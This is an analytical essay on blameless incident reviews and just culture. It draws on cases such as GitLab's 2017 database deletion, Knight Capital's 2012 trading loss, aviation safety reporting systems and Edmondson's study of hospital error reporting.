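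This answers Perrow only in part. His theory was about accidents caused by unexpected interactions, whereas many deaths in mines have well-understood causes. Leveson and colleagues also accept that loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, so a company with competitors has a reason to tighten the coupling again. Calling an accident "inevitable" also means little without a time period. At a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, an accident is certain in the long run, but the chance of one in the next 50 years is about 0.5%.

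They object that the optimists chose organizations for their good records, which does not show that the organizations' habits caused those records or would work elsewhere. Air traffic control had hardly changed in 30 years, so its staff knew the technology extremely well. The researchers also observed the aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. NASA was under more pressure. Before the Columbia accident, shuttle employees received a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a deadline for the International Space Station.

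Local decisions are also not always safe. The sailor on the carrier is allowed only to stop a landing, which is almost always the safe choice when there is little traffic nearby. But at busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. A pilot cannot prevent this alone, because it depends on how the airport arranges its traffic.

Google changes its software constantly, so it cannot copy the stability of air traffic control, but it can loosen the coupling between its systems. The wait before the quota cut was an attempt to do so, and a single message to the engineers responsible for the service might have prevented the outage.

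## How a blameless review works and where it stops

Some failures will surprise a company however carefully it looks for hazards in advance, and the people who were working at the time usually know the most about them. A blameless review is a way to get those people to tell the whole story. A company that uses it must still decide which acts it will punish.

### From hospitals and aircraft to Etsy

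Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of its 2016 book, traces the blameless approach to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can be fatal. Marx's *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001) advised hospital executives who wanted their staff to report blood transfusion mistakes. In an interview with AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, Marx recalled that safety staff in medicine and aviation had first wanted people to come forward so that they could fix the system. But people's own choices had also contributed to accidents, and it was unclear what to do about that.

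John Allspaw brought the idea to a wide audience in software in 2012 with an essay on the engineering blog of Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods where he became chief technology officer. *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, as he titled it when he later reposted it on his own blog, Kitchen Soap, argues that punishing an engineer for an outage makes the next one more likely, because her colleagues stop volunteering details. Etsy therefore let engineers who had contributed to an accident describe exactly what they did and thought, without fear of punishment.

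Google's book cites the essay. The essay contained little practical advice, as Allspaw admitted when Etsy (2016) published a guide for people who lead postmortem meetings. By then, according to *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*, Etsy staff also emailed colleagues to explain their mistakes and warn against repeating them.

The origins of "blameless postmortem" and the related term "just culture" are disputed. A commenter on The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* claims to have coined "blameless postmortem". He is presumably Allspaw, since he calls the Etsy essay "my post", but we have only his word for this claim. The American Nurses Association credits "just culture" to Marx's 2001 report, although a 1997 book by the psychologist James Reason had already discussed the idea.

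### Running the review

A company should decide in advance which events need a review. Google's teams usually require one after any data loss, after a user-visible outage that exceeds a set limit, or when an on-call engineer has to step in, for example to undo a release. They also require one if an incident took too long to resolve or if monitoring missed it. Anyone affected can ask for a review of any other event.

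The people involved then build a timeline together, as Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* describes. They explain what they did and when, what they saw, and what they expected to happen. PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem* recommends starting the timeline before the incident and working forward. It also recommends asking "what" and "how" instead of "why", since "why did you do that?" makes people justify themselves.

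Suppose the ticket company's engineer explains that customers had complained about slow searches, so she wanted the site to keep stored timetables for 30 minutes. She typed "30", but the software read the number as seconds. The servers then fetched fresh timetables so often that the database could not keep up. She had first tried the change on a test site, where it caused no problems because the site had almost no visitors.

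The group can now list the contributing causes, meaning the conditions that helped the outage happen or made it worse. The settings file did not give a unit, and the software accepted a value far below the usual range. The test site could not reveal problems that appear only under heavy traffic. Every server loaded the new file at once. If any one of these conditions had been absent, the outage would have been shorter or would not have happened.

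Each repair needs one owner, a priority, a tracking number and an end state that someone can check. "Send an alert when more than 1% of searches fail for two minutes" has a checkable end state, unlike "improve the alerts."

Another chapter called *Postmortem Culture*, in Google's 2018 workbook, compares a bad and a good postmortem of the same outage. A program for retiring old machines received an empty list of machines to erase, treated it as an absence of restrictions, and within minutes erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. The bad postmortem names the people responsible and proposes making humans less error-prone, while the good one proposes, among other things, an alert when more than a certain share of the machines disappears. Three years later Google had a similar incident and found that the earlier repairs had greatly reduced the damage. This is the company's own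 judgment about a single pair of incidents, but it concerns the repairs and not just the quality of the document.

Next, people who were not involved review the draft. At Google, senior engineers check whether the team has saved the important data, described all the effects, looked deeply enough into the causes, and prioritized the repairs sensibly. The team then shares the document as widely as possible inside the company, without any information that could identify a user. Some offices have reading clubs for old postmortems, and new engineers reenact past incidents with the original incident commander present.

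Google warns against rewarding engineers for writing postmortems but not for finishing the repairs they call for. A company could easily make that mistake because managers can read a well-written postmortem the week it is written, while a repair may take months and nobody will see any outage it prevents.

Companies can show in public that they mean what they promise. At a Google staff meeting in 2014, an engineer described how his release had taken down a critical service and how he restored it within four minutes by undoing the change. The audience of thousands applauded him, and colleagues gave him two small bonuses. Applauding someone is easier after a short outage than a long one, so employees will probably learn more from how their managers treat someone after a disaster.

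### Hindsight and the search for a cause

Everyone at the ticket company's review knows that the change failed, but the engineer did not know it would when she made it. People tend to see an event as predictable once they know it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how likely several outcomes had been. Those he had told that a particular outcome had happened rated it as more likely than those he had told nothing, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

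In an accident review, hindsight bias makes a few signals look like obvious warnings. The engineer may have seen a slight rise in the database's workload on the test site, but she probably also saw a dozen other small changes that day that meant nothing. A timeline written in the order events happened shows the important signal among the others.

A blameless review is still subject to hindsight bias. In a comment on Allspaw's blog, Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, pointed out that people in experiments still show this bias after being warned about it. He concluded that no review can be fully objective. J. Paul Reed, whom PagerDuty cites, calls the blameless postmortem a myth because people have evolved to blame one another, and recommends being "blame-aware" instead. His evolutionary explanation is hard to test, but the advice is sensible. A group that knows it is likely to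 blame someone can appoint a member to notice when it starts doing so.

Allspaw also relies heavily on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker for the principle that people do what makes sense to them at the time, given their goals, what they are paying attention to and what they believe about the situation. "She should have checked the unit" may be true, but it describes only what she did not do, without explaining why a competent person saw no reason to check.

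Taken literally, Dekker's principle is close to a tautology, because almost anything people do on purpose, including arson, makes some sense to them. It also fits slips badly, since someone who hits the wrong key did not decide to. A company therefore cannot use the principle to judge whether an employee behaved well, but it is useful advice for an interviewer, who should keep asking questions until the action looks understandable.

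Reviewers also have to choose which causes to write down. Cook observed that aircraft accident reports never list gravity as a cause, and that investigators say this is because nobody can do anything about it. Leaving out such causes is a reasonable way to find repairs, but it means a "root cause" partly reflects what the reviewers think they can change. If the ticket company's reviewers all write software, they will probably find a missing check in the software. Reviewers who list several contributing causes are less likely to stop at the one they know best.

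### GitLab's deleted database, told twice

In January 2017, GitLab, a site that hosts software projects, kept its main database on one server and a continuously updated copy on another. On the evening of January 31, an engineer deleted the main database by mistake. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the site was down for about 18 hours and permanently lost more than six hours of changes, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

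Someone who wanted to blame the engineer could tell the story like this. Late in the evening, while trying to repair the copy, he decided to empty its data folder. He did not check which server he was using, and emptied the folder on the main one instead. He noticed his mistake and stopped the command after a second or two, but only about 4.5 of GitLab's 300 gigabytes were left. Thousands of people lost their work because he was careless.

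This is accurate except for the word "carelessness". It suggests that GitLab should reprimand or retrain the engineer and take away his access to the main database. The company might also require a second person to approve every deletion, or replace the deletion command with a safer one.

The story is different if it starts earlier. At about 17:20, the engineer made a fresh copy of the database to test ways of reducing its workload. From about 19:00 the workload rose sharply, and GitLab's staff spent several hours getting it under control. They suspected spam, and later found that part of the extra work came from a program deleting the account of a GitLab employee whom a troll had reported for abuse.

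By 23:00 the second server had fallen too far behind to catch up, and the engineers had to rebuild it by hand. They emptied it and started a copying tool, which appeared to hang and gave no useful message. The tool normally waits silently until the main server begins to send data, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the tool's official documentation explained this clearly. The engineers changed some settings and tried again, but the same thing happened. At about 23:30 one of them thought that the earlier attempts might have left files behind. He went to delete them, but confused two machines whose names differed only by a 1 and a 2.

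The engineers then looked for a backup. The second server was already empty. The storage for the daily backups was also empty, because the backup program was the wrong version for the database and had been failing. The program had emailed error messages, but the receiving server had rejected them because they lacked the required authentication. GitLab could also back up whole disks but had not switched this on for the database servers, because everyone assumed the other backups were enough.

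That left a routine copy almost 24 hours old and the one from 17:20. GitLab's first report shows that the same engineer, identified only as "team-member-1", made the 17:20 copy and later deleted the database. By making that copy, he saved about 18 hours of users' work, but the version that blames him leaves this out. Restoring the data took 18 hours because GitLab had kept the copy on cheap, slow disks.

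The longer account led GitLab to a much broader set of repairs:

| Condition | Repair that GitLab planned |
| --- | --- |
| The two servers were easy to confuse | Make the command line show more clearly which machine is in use |
| The daily backup was failing and nobody knew | Monitor backups automatically |
| Nobody regularly tested whether a backup could restore the database | Run such tests automatically |
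| Routine copies could be almost a day old | Make a copy every hour |
| The instructions did not explain the copying tool's silence | Improve the instructions |
| Nobody was responsible for the backups | Appoint an owner for protecting the data |

If GitLab had only disciplined the engineer, its daily backups would have kept failing, and a broken disk could have caused the same loss a month later. The company makes a similar point about safer deletion commands, which don't protect against disk corruption. Requiring two people to approve deletions in the main database might well still be useful, and a blameless review could recommend it too. The main difference between the two accounts is how early the investigation stops.

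GitLab's analysis has gaps. GitLab used the "5 Whys" method, in which each answer prompts another "why?". One chain traces the outage back to the troll who reported the employee. The other traces the slow recovery back to nobody being responsible for testing the backups. Neither chain explains why the engineer confused the servers, although the planned change to the command line addresses that mistake. Neither identifies who should have made someone responsible for the backups. InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) lists tiredness among the conditions, but neither of GitLab's chains includes it.

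The company published the postmortem ten days after the outage, when most of the repairs had been planned but not made, so it is better evidence of what a review can find than of how much a review can improve reliability.

### Which acts a company may punish

Few people would want to punish GitLab's engineer, but an employee who comes to work drunk or harms a patient on purpose is another matter. Marx therefore rejects a completely "blame-free" system. His approach, known as just culture, protects honest mistakes but allows punishment for worse conduct. In 2001 he distinguished four overlapping kinds of conduct:

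- Human error means doing something other than what you should have done, without intending the result.
- Negligence means failing to notice a risk that you should have noticed.
- Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustifiable risk.
- An intentional rule violation means knowingly breaking a rule, whether or not you think it is dangerous.

Marx's later and better-known version has three categories. The employer consoles someone who made an error, coaches someone whose behavior was "at-risk", and punishes someone who was reckless. Behavior is at-risk when someone makes a choice that increases risk but does not see the danger or wrongly believes the risk is justified. An example is a shortcut that everyone on the ward takes.

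His examples from 2001 show why the harm done is a poor guide to guilt. In one, a hospital worker draws blood early in the morning, and the bright light annoys the patient. To turn it off sooner, she labels the tubes at the nurses' station instead of at the bedside, which she knows is against the rules. She mistakenly puts her patient's name on another tube lying there, and the patient later receives the wrong blood and has a fairly severe reaction. In another, a technologist is supposed to have a second person check a unit of blood, but she dislikes the supervisor on duty, so she forges an absent colleague's initials on the form. The blood is correct and nobody is harmed.

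The forger behaved much worse, but a hospital that punishes by results would discipline only the worker who wanted to spare her patient the light. Marx also asks what that worker would have said if she had expected punishment for breaking the rule. She might have claimed she followed the procedure and didn't know how the mistake happened, and the hospital would have learned nothing about labeling at the nurses' station.

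Another way to sort these cases is James Reason's substitution test, which Envision Health, a medical company, phrases as whether any equivalently trained employee would have done the same thing. If so, replacing the person would not help, because the successor would probably make the same mistake. The ticket company's engineer would likely pass, since most of her colleagues would also have expected the setting to be in minutes.

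But the test can excuse a bad habit if the whole team shares it. Before the Challenger disaster, another NASA engineer with the same training might also have accepted the damaged seals. The test shows that punishing one person would be unfair, but not that the practice was safe. People who apply the test also know how the event ended, so they may overestimate how carefully they would have acted.

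The Friday Deploy suggests that if one person keeps causing incidents, the problem probably lies with that person, while a mistake that many people make points to the system. But a person's record can mislead, because a company may give its riskiest work to its best engineer, who will then have more incidents than a colleague who only edits help pages. A fair comparison would have to consider how many risky changes each person makes. Google also warns against stigmatizing people or teams that write many postmortems.

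### Dekker's objection

Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, argues that these schemes cannot draw the clear line they promise, and that the important question is who gets to draw it. Whether conduct was negligent depends on what is "reasonable", "prudent" or "normal", and someone has to decide that after the event. A company may ask whether an employee knowingly broke a procedure, but people often have to adapt procedures to get their work done.

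Dekker gives the example of a surgeon who moved from Britain to New Zealand, where three of his patients died during or immediately after surgery. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. An investigator could also ask whether the country prepared foreign doctors properly, or why nobody regularly tested surgeons' skills, as airlines do with pilots. The hospital had given him medical students as assistants instead of junior doctors. Each explanation leads to a different remedy, and a criminal court mostly considers the one that ends in punishment.

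He finds the same difficulty in a European directive that protects people from prosecution over incidents they report, except for gross negligence. The state's own courts decide which cases are protected, so an air traffic controller cannot know in advance whether she could be prosecuted over an incident she reports.

Dekker goes further and claims that no act is culpable in itself, because guilt depends on how people choose to describe it. This is harder to accept, because any accurate description of what the technologist did when she forged her colleague's initials must include the deceit. She may have worked under an unbearable supervisor, and a hospital should find that out, but the deceit would remain. Dekker admits that people can judge whether an act is culpable, but he objects to guidance that treats culpability as a fact to be discovered.

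A company can decide in advance who will judge. The employee's manager is a poor choice, because the review may find that the manager's decisions contributed to the incident. Etsy relied on the people who do the work to say where the line is, since they know which shortcuts are normal. But they may be too lenient with each other, especially when strangers suffer the consequences. A small panel of colleagues and outsiders would probably be fairer than the manager or the colleagues alone, as long as its members do not also run the blameless review.

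### Sabotage and budget cuts

Suppose the ticket company's engineer had entered the wrong value on purpose because she was angry about a missed promotion. The promise of a blameless review should not protect her, and a company can say so openly without frightening people who make honest mistakes. But the technical problem would be the same, since one person could still take down the whole site in a minute. The company should fix that whether the engineer acted in anger or mistook the unit.

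Nobody knows at the start of a review whether the act was deliberate. If the person leading the review finds signs of sabotage, she should stop and pass the case to someone else, and the company should have announced this rule beforehand. Otherwise the company will have promised people safety to get them to talk and then used what they said against them, and their colleagues will talk less freely next time.

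A manager who cuts the safety budget is a harder case. Suppose the ticket company had planned to release changes to one percent of its servers first, and a manager canceled the project to save $200,000. After the outage, reviewers should examine her decision as carefully as the engineer's typing error. They should ask what she knew about the risk, which targets she had to meet, and who set them. If they examine only the last person to touch the system, all the attention will still fall on the engineer, even if the review doesn't explicitly blame anyone.

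If the outage cost the company $20,000, and experts had told the manager to expect one like it every few years, canceling the project was a reasonable way to accept a residual risk. But if the engineers had warned her in writing that a long outage was likely, and she hid the warning from her own boss, her conduct looks reckless in Marx's sense. She also had weeks to think and the power to ask for more information, neither of which GitLab's engineer had at 23:30.

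The substitution test can become an excuse here, because another manager with the same targets might also have canceled the project. That may be a reason to look at the directors who set the targets, but they could point to the investors in turn. If every level passes responsibility upward, nobody has to answer for the decision. The company can avoid this by recording who accepted the risk at the time. It can also remove someone from a job she does badly without treating her as a criminal, because nobody has a right to a senior position.

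### Knight Capital and the regulator

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight had written new code for the program that sent its customers' orders to the stock market, and a technician installed it on only seven of the eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

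The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on. The function originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. But in 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest the function. When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders after customers' orders were complete. It produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

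Before the market opened, Knight's software sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the old function. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not usually read them as they arrived. Once the trouble began, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made things worse, because those servers then activated the old function too.

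The SEC found that Knight had broken a rule requiring firms to control the risks of their market access. It announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was against the firm, not the technician who missed the server.

In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), Allspaw argues that engineers should not read the SEC's order as a postmortem, because it compares what Knight did with what the rules required and does not explain why anyone thought their actions were sensible. Allspaw would have asked what made the technician confident that all eight servers had the new code, whether employees had seen similar emails before, and why undoing the change looked like a good idea. Google's engineers applauded their colleague in 2014 for the same step, undoing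 the latest change.

He also asks whether readers would think Knight equally imprudent if it had lost only $1,000. Most people would probably judge it less harshly, even though its precautions would have been the same. Psychologists call this tendency outcome bias.

A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that the SEC had demanded automatic limits on trading in 2010, two years before the accident, so expecting them was not hindsight. Allspaw answered that the rule required only "appropriate" limits, and that ten trading firms would understand the word in ten different ways.

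The commenter has the better argument on this point. Firms could disagree about the right limit, but Knight had no firm-wide limit that automatically stopped its orders. Such a limit would have reduced the loss whatever the cause, without anyone having to foresee a forgotten server. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the real market. It fixed that problem but did not broadly examine its protection against wrong orders. Allspaw considers it hindsight to pick out this event, but the loss was large and Knight knew about it at the time, so Knight already had good reason to do a thorough review.

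Allspaw is still right that the order leaves important questions open. The SEC suggests that a second technician could have caught the missed server, but that depends on what they would have looked at. If both technicians relied on the same screen, which wrongly showed eight successful installations, the second would have missed the server too.

A regulator has to decide whether a firm broke the law, which gives the firm good reason to say as little as possible. An inquiry meant to learn from the accident needs different rules because it depends on employees telling it as much as they can. In American aviation, the FAA makes and enforces the rules, and a separate organization, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. Allspaw notes that electronic trading had no equivalent of the safety board, so people used the regulator's findings as an explanation.

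### What the organization still owes

Blameless reviews need to separate punishing individuals from the duties of the organization. A company can decide not to punish an engineer and still have to repair the system, tell the people it harmed, and compensate them. Without that separation, executives could escape blame too, and the company could describe its own negligence as a set of unfortunate conditions.

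Dekker makes part of this distinction when he contrasts backward-looking accountability, which means finding someone to punish, with forward-looking accountability, which means deciding who must change what. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* recommends blameless reviews for the forward-looking kind. Allspaw likewise says Etsy's engineers are not "off the hook", because they have to help prevent the next failure. Forward-looking accountability works for repairs, but customers who have lost something may also want an apology and their money back.

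An organization can compensate people it has harmed before anyone has proved an individual's guilt. If the ticket company has promised refunds when the site is down for more than an hour, customers should get them whether the cause was a typing error or a flood. A hospital can pay an injured patient without dismissing the nurse. A fine paid to a regulator does not by itself repay the people harmed. In Knight's case, the SEC found that the firm's orders had moved share prices so much that some other traders got worse prices.

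GitLab met some of these duties. It kept public notes during the outage, streamed the recovery on YouTube and published its list of repairs. The chief executive apologized personally, and the postmortem left out the engineer's name. The engineer had added his own name to an earlier document, but GitLab decided to remove names in future because others might not be comfortable with being named.

An executive risks little by apologizing if nothing follows from the apology. GitLab admitted that nobody had been responsible for testing the backups, and assigning that responsibility is part of a manager's job. A board could accept the blameless review in full and still ask the chief executive why nobody had been given the job, then ask a year later whether the company had finished the repairs. It could reasonably replace an executive who had repeatedly postponed them.

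These duties can conflict with the promise that makes people talk. Customers who sue may demand the review as evidence, and the company's lawyers may then advise engineers to write less. Keeping the whole review secret would protect the engineers, but it would also protect the executives and prevent customers from checking whether the company has fixed anything. A better compromise is to publish the facts and the repairs without employees' names, but to give the job titles of those who made important management decisions.

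## Whether people report more when they are not punished

Supporters of blameless reviews claim that people report more mistakes when they do not expect punishment, and that more reports lead to less harm. Each claim needs its own evidence, because protection could increase reporting without making anything safer. For example, the ticket company's engineers might report every near miss while nobody reads the reports. Aviation has the longest record of protecting people who report, and the best-known study comes from hospitals.

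### The American system for pilots and controllers

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Washington through clouds when its crew misunderstood air traffic control and flew into a mountain in northern Virginia. All 92 people on board died. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Connell, 2017) notes that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had reported the incident, but according to *Secret is safe*, published by the American pilots' association AOPA, the FAA said it did not know what to do with the information. The warning never reached the TWA crew, even though fear of punishment had not stopped United from reporting.

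The FAA started a reporting program in April 1975, and most aviation organizations opposed it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, explains that they distrusted the FAA, which could fine pilots or suspend their licenses, and believed it had manipulated or left out data they gave it for an earlier study. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports as an "honest broker". The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976. Its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*, describes it as voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent.

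NASA staff first checked each report for crimes and accidents, and passed reports of these to the authorities with the reporter's name. An analyst removed every identifying detail from all other reports, within 72 hours if possible, but could first phone the reporter with questions. Staff returned the strip of the form with the reporter's name on it to the reporter as proof of filing.

Under the original rule, the FAA waived punishment for everyone involved in an incident if any one of them notified NASA within five days. Accidents and crimes did not qualify. In cases of recklessness, gross negligence or willful misconduct, the FAA could still punish someone, but only on evidence it had found without the report.

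In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the immunity. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in two years, while the FAA had completed 324. One airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. A congressman replied that in more than a quarter of the blocked cases, the FAA had not asked NASA in time whether a report existed.

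They settled on a narrower immunity that covered only the person who filed the report. That person had to file within ten days and have no earlier violation since the program began. The FAA could record a violation but would not impose a fine or suspension. It still offers limited immunity to people who report.

The system's designers expected 2,000 reports a year and soon received more than 5,000. By 2012 the number was around 61,000, according to General Aviation News' *Increasing safety one report at a time* (2012). Most of that growth came after the FAA narrowed the immunity, so reporting does not seem to depend closely on how generous the rule is. But the narrower rule may itself have raised the count, because a colleague's report no longer protected the rest of the crew. Each crew member then had a reason to file, and one incident could produce several reports, as Eisenbraun predicted.

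Eisenbraun also found that reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over, and treated this as apparent support for immunity. But he cites a 1975 FAA circular for the decision to waive punishment, so the FAA had probably offered immunity in its own unsuccessful program. If so, reports increased mostly because they went to NASA instead of the FAA, since pilots had little reason to trust a promise of immunity from the agency that would otherwise punish them.

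An older FAA program is better evidence that immunity itself increases reporting. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA collected reports of near misses between aircraft. It withdrew immunity for people who reported them after about a year, and reports then fell so far that the FAA abandoned the program.

### Denmark and the Netherlands

In 1997 a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to disclose the contents of reports it had received. The next year it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of the authority's directors (Christensen, 2007). The airlines had complained about the disclosure, and the accident investigators stopped giving the authority extra information.

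Air traffic controllers in Denmark were not reporting when aircraft came too close together, because they feared sanctions, according to *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, an article in the aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary. Denmark's parliament changed the law in 2001. Under the new law, anyone who reports an incident within 72 hours is safe from prosecution and discipline, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. People can be punished for revealing a reporter's identity or for failing to report.

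Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) gives results from the system's first two years. Reports about flight operations, which pilots had also filed under the old system, rose by more than 75%. In 2002 the authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds, of which about 24% (roughly 870) concerned air traffic control. The paper says that such incidents had previously gone unreported, but it gives no earlier count from which to calculate the increase in reporting by controllers.

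The 75% may also overstate what the law achieved. If pilots' reports had halved by 1998 and stayed there until 2001, an increase of 75% would bring them back to only about 88% of the 1996 level. In that case, the law might mostly have reversed the drop caused by the disclosure. The law both protected reporters and made reporting compulsory, and the figures cannot show how much of the increase came from each change.

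The Netherlands had an experience more like Denmark's in 1997. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew at Amsterdam's airport abandoned a takeoff in poor visibility because a Boeing 747 under tow was crossing the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. The journalist Moxon reports that incident reports still fell by half, according to figures from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization.

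Each of these cases has a weakness, but together they are fairly convincing. Reports fell in three countries after the authorities withdrew immunity, disclosed what people had written or prosecuted someone, and rose in two countries after the authorities offered better protection. A general trend toward more reporting could explain the increases but not the declines. The cases also suggest that people worry about more than formal penalties, since Denmark disclosed reports without punishing anyone and the Dutch controllers went free.

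Even staff who are protected from punishment may leave many incidents unreported. A Eurocontrol official told FlightGlobal that for every incident a controller reports, probably more than ten go unreported. This is only his guess, but if the ratio were ten to one, a 75% increase in reports would raise the share of incidents reported from 9% to 16%.

### Edmondson's hospital study

Amy Edmondson, who studied how organizations learn, expected well-led hospital units to make fewer medication errors. She published the opposite result in 1996, and Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes her paper in detail.

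Edmondson studied eight randomly selected units in two city teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. The units' error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, counting errors that harmed a patient and those that could have. Edmondson separately surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their units, and 159 replied.

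Units whose staff rated the nurse manager highly had more detected errors. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of the units matched exactly. The result held when Edmondson allowed for the severity of patients' illnesses. She concluded that the number of detected errors depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them.

The number of reported errors can be misleading. In an invented example, one ward makes 20 errors in a month and reports 16 of them, while another makes 40 and reports 8. The second ward makes twice as many errors but appears to make half as many. A hospital that rewarded low numbers would reward the more dangerous ward and encourage the other to report less.

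Several details support Edmondson's explanation. The correlation with the manager's rating was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 for errors that also appeared in the charts, which depend less on people's willingness to speak. Drug reactions that nobody could have prevented showed no relationship with the ratings. A second researcher, who had not seen the error counts or the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception. The manager of the most open unit considered a "nonpunitive environment" essential, while a nurse in the most authoritarian unit who had hurt a patient said that the manager had made her feel "on trial".

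But the sample was only eight units. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.74 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.05 and 0.95, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could also be chance. The survey item closest to punishment asked whether mistakes were "held against you", and its correlation with detected errors was weaker (0.44) and not statistically significant. Because Edmondson did not change how any manager behaved, the study also cannot show whether open managers make nurses more willing to report or units that already talk freely give their managers better ratings.

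Edmondson acknowledged that her data could not separate the errors people made from the errors they reported. The study therefore gives some support to the claim that people report more when they are protected from punishment, but it cannot show whether the open units harmed fewer patients. It does give a strong reason not to measure safety by counting reports. If reports double after a company adopts blameless reviews, the work has not necessarily become more dangerous.

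### Reports that lead to no repair

Edmondson and Anita Tucker later examined how hospitals deal with everyday problems, such as missing supplies or medicines. They observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals chosen for their reputation for good nursing. Each nurse ran into a problem nearly once an hour. In 93% of cases the nurse worked around the problem and told nobody who could have removed the cause. For instance, a nurse would take supplies from the next unit, which might then run short.

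Tucker and Edmondson attributed this less to fear than to the nurses' lack of spare time and their pride in solving problems alone. Few people feel ashamed that a supply cupboard is empty, and a promise not to punish the nurses would have changed little.

Software engineers describe similar obstacles. For *Learning From Software Failures*, Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten engineers who write flight software at a national space research center. The team expected careful procedures there because a mistake can ruin a mission. They compared the answers with five earlier interviews in defense, healthcare, manufacturing and the car industry. Two researchers sorted the transcripts by theme and agreed on 92% of the labels in the one transcript they used to check their agreement.

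All ten engineers said that the same kinds of failure kept recurring, and none described a standard procedure for learning from them. Half said that nobody wrote the lessons down. The most senior engineer had prepared questionnaires for reviewing failures, but no one else mentioned them. He also recalled a distressed project manager who called because a satellite would not start. The engineer recognized the fault because his colleagues had fixed it three months earlier, but the fix had not reached the manager's project, just as the United crew's warning in 1974 had not reached the people who needed it.

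The main obstacles the engineers described were a lack of time, knowledge lost when colleagues left, and notes scattered across several systems. Fear of punishment was not among them. An engineer in the car industry said that his company had traced several failures to the same root cause but "never prioritize getting it fixed". He did not know whether anyone checked that the agreed repairs were finished.

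The sample was only ten engineers, all from one department. The lead researcher was an intern there, and two of the engineers he interviewed co-wrote the paper, though they did not collect or analyze the data. Interviews can show that reviews fail in these ways, but not how often. They also cannot show what a well-run review would achieve, and Anandayuvaraj and colleagues point out that there is no established way to measure its value.

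### Whether more reports mean less harm

Some reports have led to the removal of a danger. A pilot flying near Las Vegas on a moonless night followed directions from air traffic control at 3,500 feet, then learned that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. He reported it to NASA, which had already received a similar report. NASA told the FAA, and the FAA changed the procedure. Other early reports led an airport to resurface a runway that became slippery in the rain. These changes probably made flying safer, but nobody can say how many accidents they prevented, or whether the FAA would have found the problems anyway.

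Bond thought the FAA would have had the information anyway. His regional directors unanimously told him that the reports contained nothing significant they did not already know. They had an interest in saying so, because the reports sometimes contradicted the FAA. But even the system's advisory committee, which strongly supported it, admitted in 1979 that the system had not yet caused significant changes in how American aviation was organized. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a later paper, says that a joint evaluation by the FAA and NASA again found a need for improvements, when the system was receiving 32,000 reports a year.

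Flying has become much safer since 1976, but it is unclear how much the reports contributed, because aircraft, radar and training improved over the same years. Crews also received equipment that warns them of rising ground, which might have saved Flight 514 even if nobody had reported anything.

Denmark's figures on runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway without permission, come closer to a test. The reports pointed to a problem among private pilots, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout. The authority began a safety campaign in the autumn of 2002. Christensen gives the number of reported incursions by private aircraft:

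| Year | Reported incursions |
| --- | --- |
| 2002 | 23 |
| 2003 | 52 |
| 2004 | 31 |
| 2005 | 18 |
| 2006 | 9 |

Reports may have jumped in 2003 because the campaign made pilots more likely to report, and later fallen because pilots had become more careful. The fall was large, and nothing suggests that Danish pilots had lost confidence in the system, but they may have grown tired of reporting or flown less at that airport. The authority had no other count of incursions to compare with the reports, so the figures are encouraging but not conclusive.

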